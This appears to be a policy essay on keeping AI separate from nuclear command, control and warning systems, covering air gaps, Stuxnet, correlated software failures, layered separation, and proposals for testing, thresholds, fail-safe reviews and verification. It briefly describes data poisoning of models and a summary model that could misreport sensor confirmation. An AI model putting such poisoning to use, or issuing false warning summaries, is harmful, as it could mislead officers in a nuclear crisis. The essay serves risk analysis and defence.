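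One-way links are awkward to use because the receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived or ask for a missing part, so the sender has to transmit several copies. On an isolated network, staff must carry in software updates by hand, which delays security fixes and gives attackers another way in. In 2008 a malicious program on a USB drive got into classified American military networks. Connecting a spare cable or a maintenance laptop can break the isolation just as easily.

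### Site: no civilian services in the building

If command equipment is in a building with no civilian customers, an enemy who bombs a commercial data centre does not hit nuclear command by accident. The separation also protects civilian data, such as hospital records, from attacks on the command centre, and keeps out the technicians and visitors whom other customers would bring.

The state has to pay for buildings, guards, generators and spare capacity, whose cost a cloud company would spread over thousands of customers. An enemy would also know where to aim if there were only one dedicated site, as Schneider's predictions suggest, so the state needs several. These sites can still depend on the same power station, or on telephone lines that meet at one point, as SAC's did in 1961.

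### Faults that cross without a connection

Isolation does not keep out a fault that arrives with the equipment. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread on removable drives and probably reached the plant through contractors. While it interfered with the centrifuges, it replayed recordings of normal readings, so the plant appeared to operators to be working properly. Natanz was not part of a nuclear warning system, but the case shows that an attacker can feed false readings to operators inside an isolated facility.

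Two systems that share software can fail in the same way even if no data passes between them. On 1 January 2000, a fault related to the date change disrupted the ground system that processed images from American spy satellites. Companies around the world had been preparing for the same kind of fault in their own computers, most of which had no connection to the satellite system.

Faults can also enter an isolated network through its suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. An isolated network would not have received the update automatically, but its staff would have brought the fault in if they had copied the update across by hand without testing it.

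An AI model may already be faulty when the military buys it. If an attacker plants misleading images on public websites, a hospital's model and a military command's model could both learn from them. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists such data poisoning among the dangers of using AI in nuclear operations.

The usual defence is to buy the two warning chains from different suppliers and never update both at once, but this helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software for the same simplified missile-defence problem. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because different people had found the same parts of the problem hard. Models that two companies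 train on the same public data could also fail on the same inputs.

### One tool through five layers

Suppose a warning centre sends satellite and radar reports to a language model in a commercial data centre that also stores a hospital's records. The model returns a short summary for the duty officer, such as "twelve missiles, confirmed by two types of sensor". The table applies one layer of separation at a time.

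| Layer | Change | Danger it reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The model summarises only past alarms, for training | An officer acts on a false summary | Live reports may still pass through the same cloud |
| Model and computing | A fixed copy runs on military computers | An untested update or an attack on the public service changes the summary | The copy has the original's flaws |
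| Data | Satellite and radar reports reach the officer directly as well | The summary hides a disagreement between the sensors | An officer short of time reads only the summary |
| Network | The model receives data through an outward link, and its text appears on a separate screen | The model or its host alters the live display | Secrets leak, or the text on the separate screen misleads |
| Site | The computers move to a building without civilian customers | A strike on the cloud disables the tool, or a strike on the tool harms the hospital | The building shares power or telephone lines with others |

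Strict separation would rule out the live tool at the function layer. If the state kept the tool and made the other four changes, the model could still write "confirmed by two types of sensor" when the radar had detected nothing. Removing the tool but leaving the sensor reports in the commercial cloud would still let an intruder there falsify them. The best trade-off is probably to remove the live summary and take the reports out of the cloud. The officer would lose some convenience but little warning time, because a summary does not help a radar detect a missile sooner.

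### What four proposals would forbid, permit and require

The project closest in name to this approach is still developing its recommendations. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint effort with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce specific policy options, but does not yet list any forbidden uses. The partners plan to test the options for American conditions in tabletop exercises, then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The partners consider the American principle of positive human action necessary, but not enough to prevent every kind of accident.

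The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* is more specific about tests. STRATCOM, three Pentagon bodies and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads would write the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. They would measure how often a model invents content when given data like those it would handle in service, and watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also have specialists stage test attacks on both the system and its users. Oversight would be stricter for early warning than for modelling how warheads age, though the memo notes that even a model of warhead ageing could leak weapons data.

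The number of tests required could be a problem. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model misleads its operators in fewer than one alarm in 1,000, the Pentagon would therefore need about 3,000 realistic exercises without a failure. At eight a day, that would take more than a year, and the count would start again whenever the developer changed the model. STRATCOM would also help write and apply the tests for technology it wants to adopt.

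Saltini's thresholds depend more on the consequences of a failure than on how often one occurs. She would assess three things together: the model's characteristics, its role in or near the command system, and the human control and backup around it. Under her thresholds, no AI failure may lead to catastrophe. An opaque image model with no backup would be high-risk in early warning, but it could be useful if engineers largely solved its security and false-detection problems and another system duplicated its work. Designers can apply this test without knowing the exact failure rate, by assuming the model is wrong and tracing the consequences. Saltini has not yet turned the three factors into a scale, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the same tool.

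The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, takes a broader approach and calls on all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as earlier ones could, that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that tests can adequately validate a technology.

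| Proposal | Forbids | Permits | Requires | Effect on the live summary tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks project | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Undecided |
| Federation's framework | No particular use | Uses that pass an assessment suited to their risk | Tests of accuracy, operators and security | Allowed only after demanding tests |
| Saltini's thresholds | Any use whose failure could be catastrophic | Narrow tasks with backup and oversight, and some training uses | Assessment of the model, its role and the safeguards around it | Forbidden unless officers can check it independently in time |
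| Fail-safe reviews | No particular use | Uses that reviewers consider safe enough | Independent, periodic reviews | Depends on the reviewers finding it and judging it |

These proposals would work better together. Fail-safe reviewers could find AI that nobody had listed as part of nuclear command, Saltini's threshold could rule out the worst uses, and the Federation's tests could apply to the rest. A fail-safe review, which includes related systems, could also cover telephone lines like those that failed in 1961. The Federation's framework would miss such lines because they contain no AI.

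### Two hundred components and the few that matter most

One objection is that it is too late to separate anything. The Federation's memo counts more than 200 components in American NC3 and reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors. General Cotton told a conference in 2024 that AI could help integrate nuclear and conventional operations. Complete separation would require reversing that plan and rebuilding much of the system, including equipment that conventional forces use every day.

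The objection is convincing against complete separation, but protecting only the most dangerous paths takes less work. Among 200 components there are 19,900 pairs, and a fault might in principle pass between the two components in any pair. If 12 of the components carried warnings from the sensors to the president, engineers would have to examine only the 2,322 pairs that include at least one of those 12, or about 12% of the total. They could start with any computer that handles data from both kinds of sensor and with the equipment that authenticates launch orders. Payroll and most logistics could stay on shared systems.

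One of the repairs after the chip fault of 1980 was to have SAC check NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data. This protected one dangerous path and left the rest of the network in place.

It is hard to know which paths are the most dangerous. Shanahan points out that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but insufficient. SAC believed its telephone lines were separate until they all failed on the same morning. Reviewers would therefore have to keep looking for dangerous paths after the first repairs, and a list of protected paths could never guarantee that they had found them all.

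It makes sense to start early, because the United States is replacing or modernising nearly every part of its nuclear forces, and a separate link costs less to specify before installation than after. If nuclear uses of AI are still a low priority at the Pentagon, as Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), there is time to set limits before many more components depend on AI.

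### What rivals could check

Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they cannot inspect software that way, and engineers can copy or replace software in minutes. The inspected country could change the program after an inspection or keep another system elsewhere. Giving inspectors enough access to check the software would also expose the warning system's weaknesses to the country most likely to exploit them. Even with full access, an inspector could not work out everything a trained model might do by examining its weights.

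A digital fingerprint would solve a small part of this problem. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A host could use one to show that a program had stayed the same between two visits without revealing the program's contents. The fingerprint would not show what the program does or whether the command centre uses it.

Governments could begin by declaring how they use AI in nuclear operations. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on that use and on their safeguards, in addition to independent audits. A useful declaration would list the functions that contain no trained model and the sensors officers can consult directly. Its terms would need careful definition. Su and colleagues write that in China NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers infrastructure for monitoring, planning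 and directing forces. The same promise to keep AI out of NC3 could therefore cover more functions in one country than in the other.

Chinese and American specialists have suggested wording for some of these promises. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of meaningful human control and a ban on autonomous AI attacks against nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes allowing only humans to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command. These rules would not be easy to verify, but a government accused of breaking one would have a specific commitment to answer for.

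Exercises can reveal things that a declaration cannot. For example, two governments could rehearse an incident in which one side's AI agent enters the other's warning network by mistake, and see how long it takes to reach someone who can explain. Russia and the United States went further than a rehearsal around New Year 2000, when their officers watched missile-warning data together at a centre in Colorado in case the date change caused a false alarm. They could compare what the sensors had detected without inspecting each other's software.

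Inspectors could also look at physical equipment. They could see that a link has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, that launching a missile requires two mechanical keys, or that a command site has no commercial customers. A visit would not rule out a hidden cable or a second site, but hiding hardware is harder than changing a program. The nuclear-armed states would probably resist even this access. A domestic auditor with security clearance could see more, but rivals would have to decide whether to believe the auditor's report.

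Talks have not reached the stage of verifying separation. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September have no means of verification or enforcement. It treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

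The lack of verification matters less for some layers than for others. A state that gives its officers independent sensor data or moves its warning computers off a commercial cloud protects itself from false alarms whether or not its rivals do the same. A unilateral ban on AI in warning is harder to sustain if leaders believe a rival's AI gives it faster or better information, because they cannot check the rival's systems and may fear falling behind.
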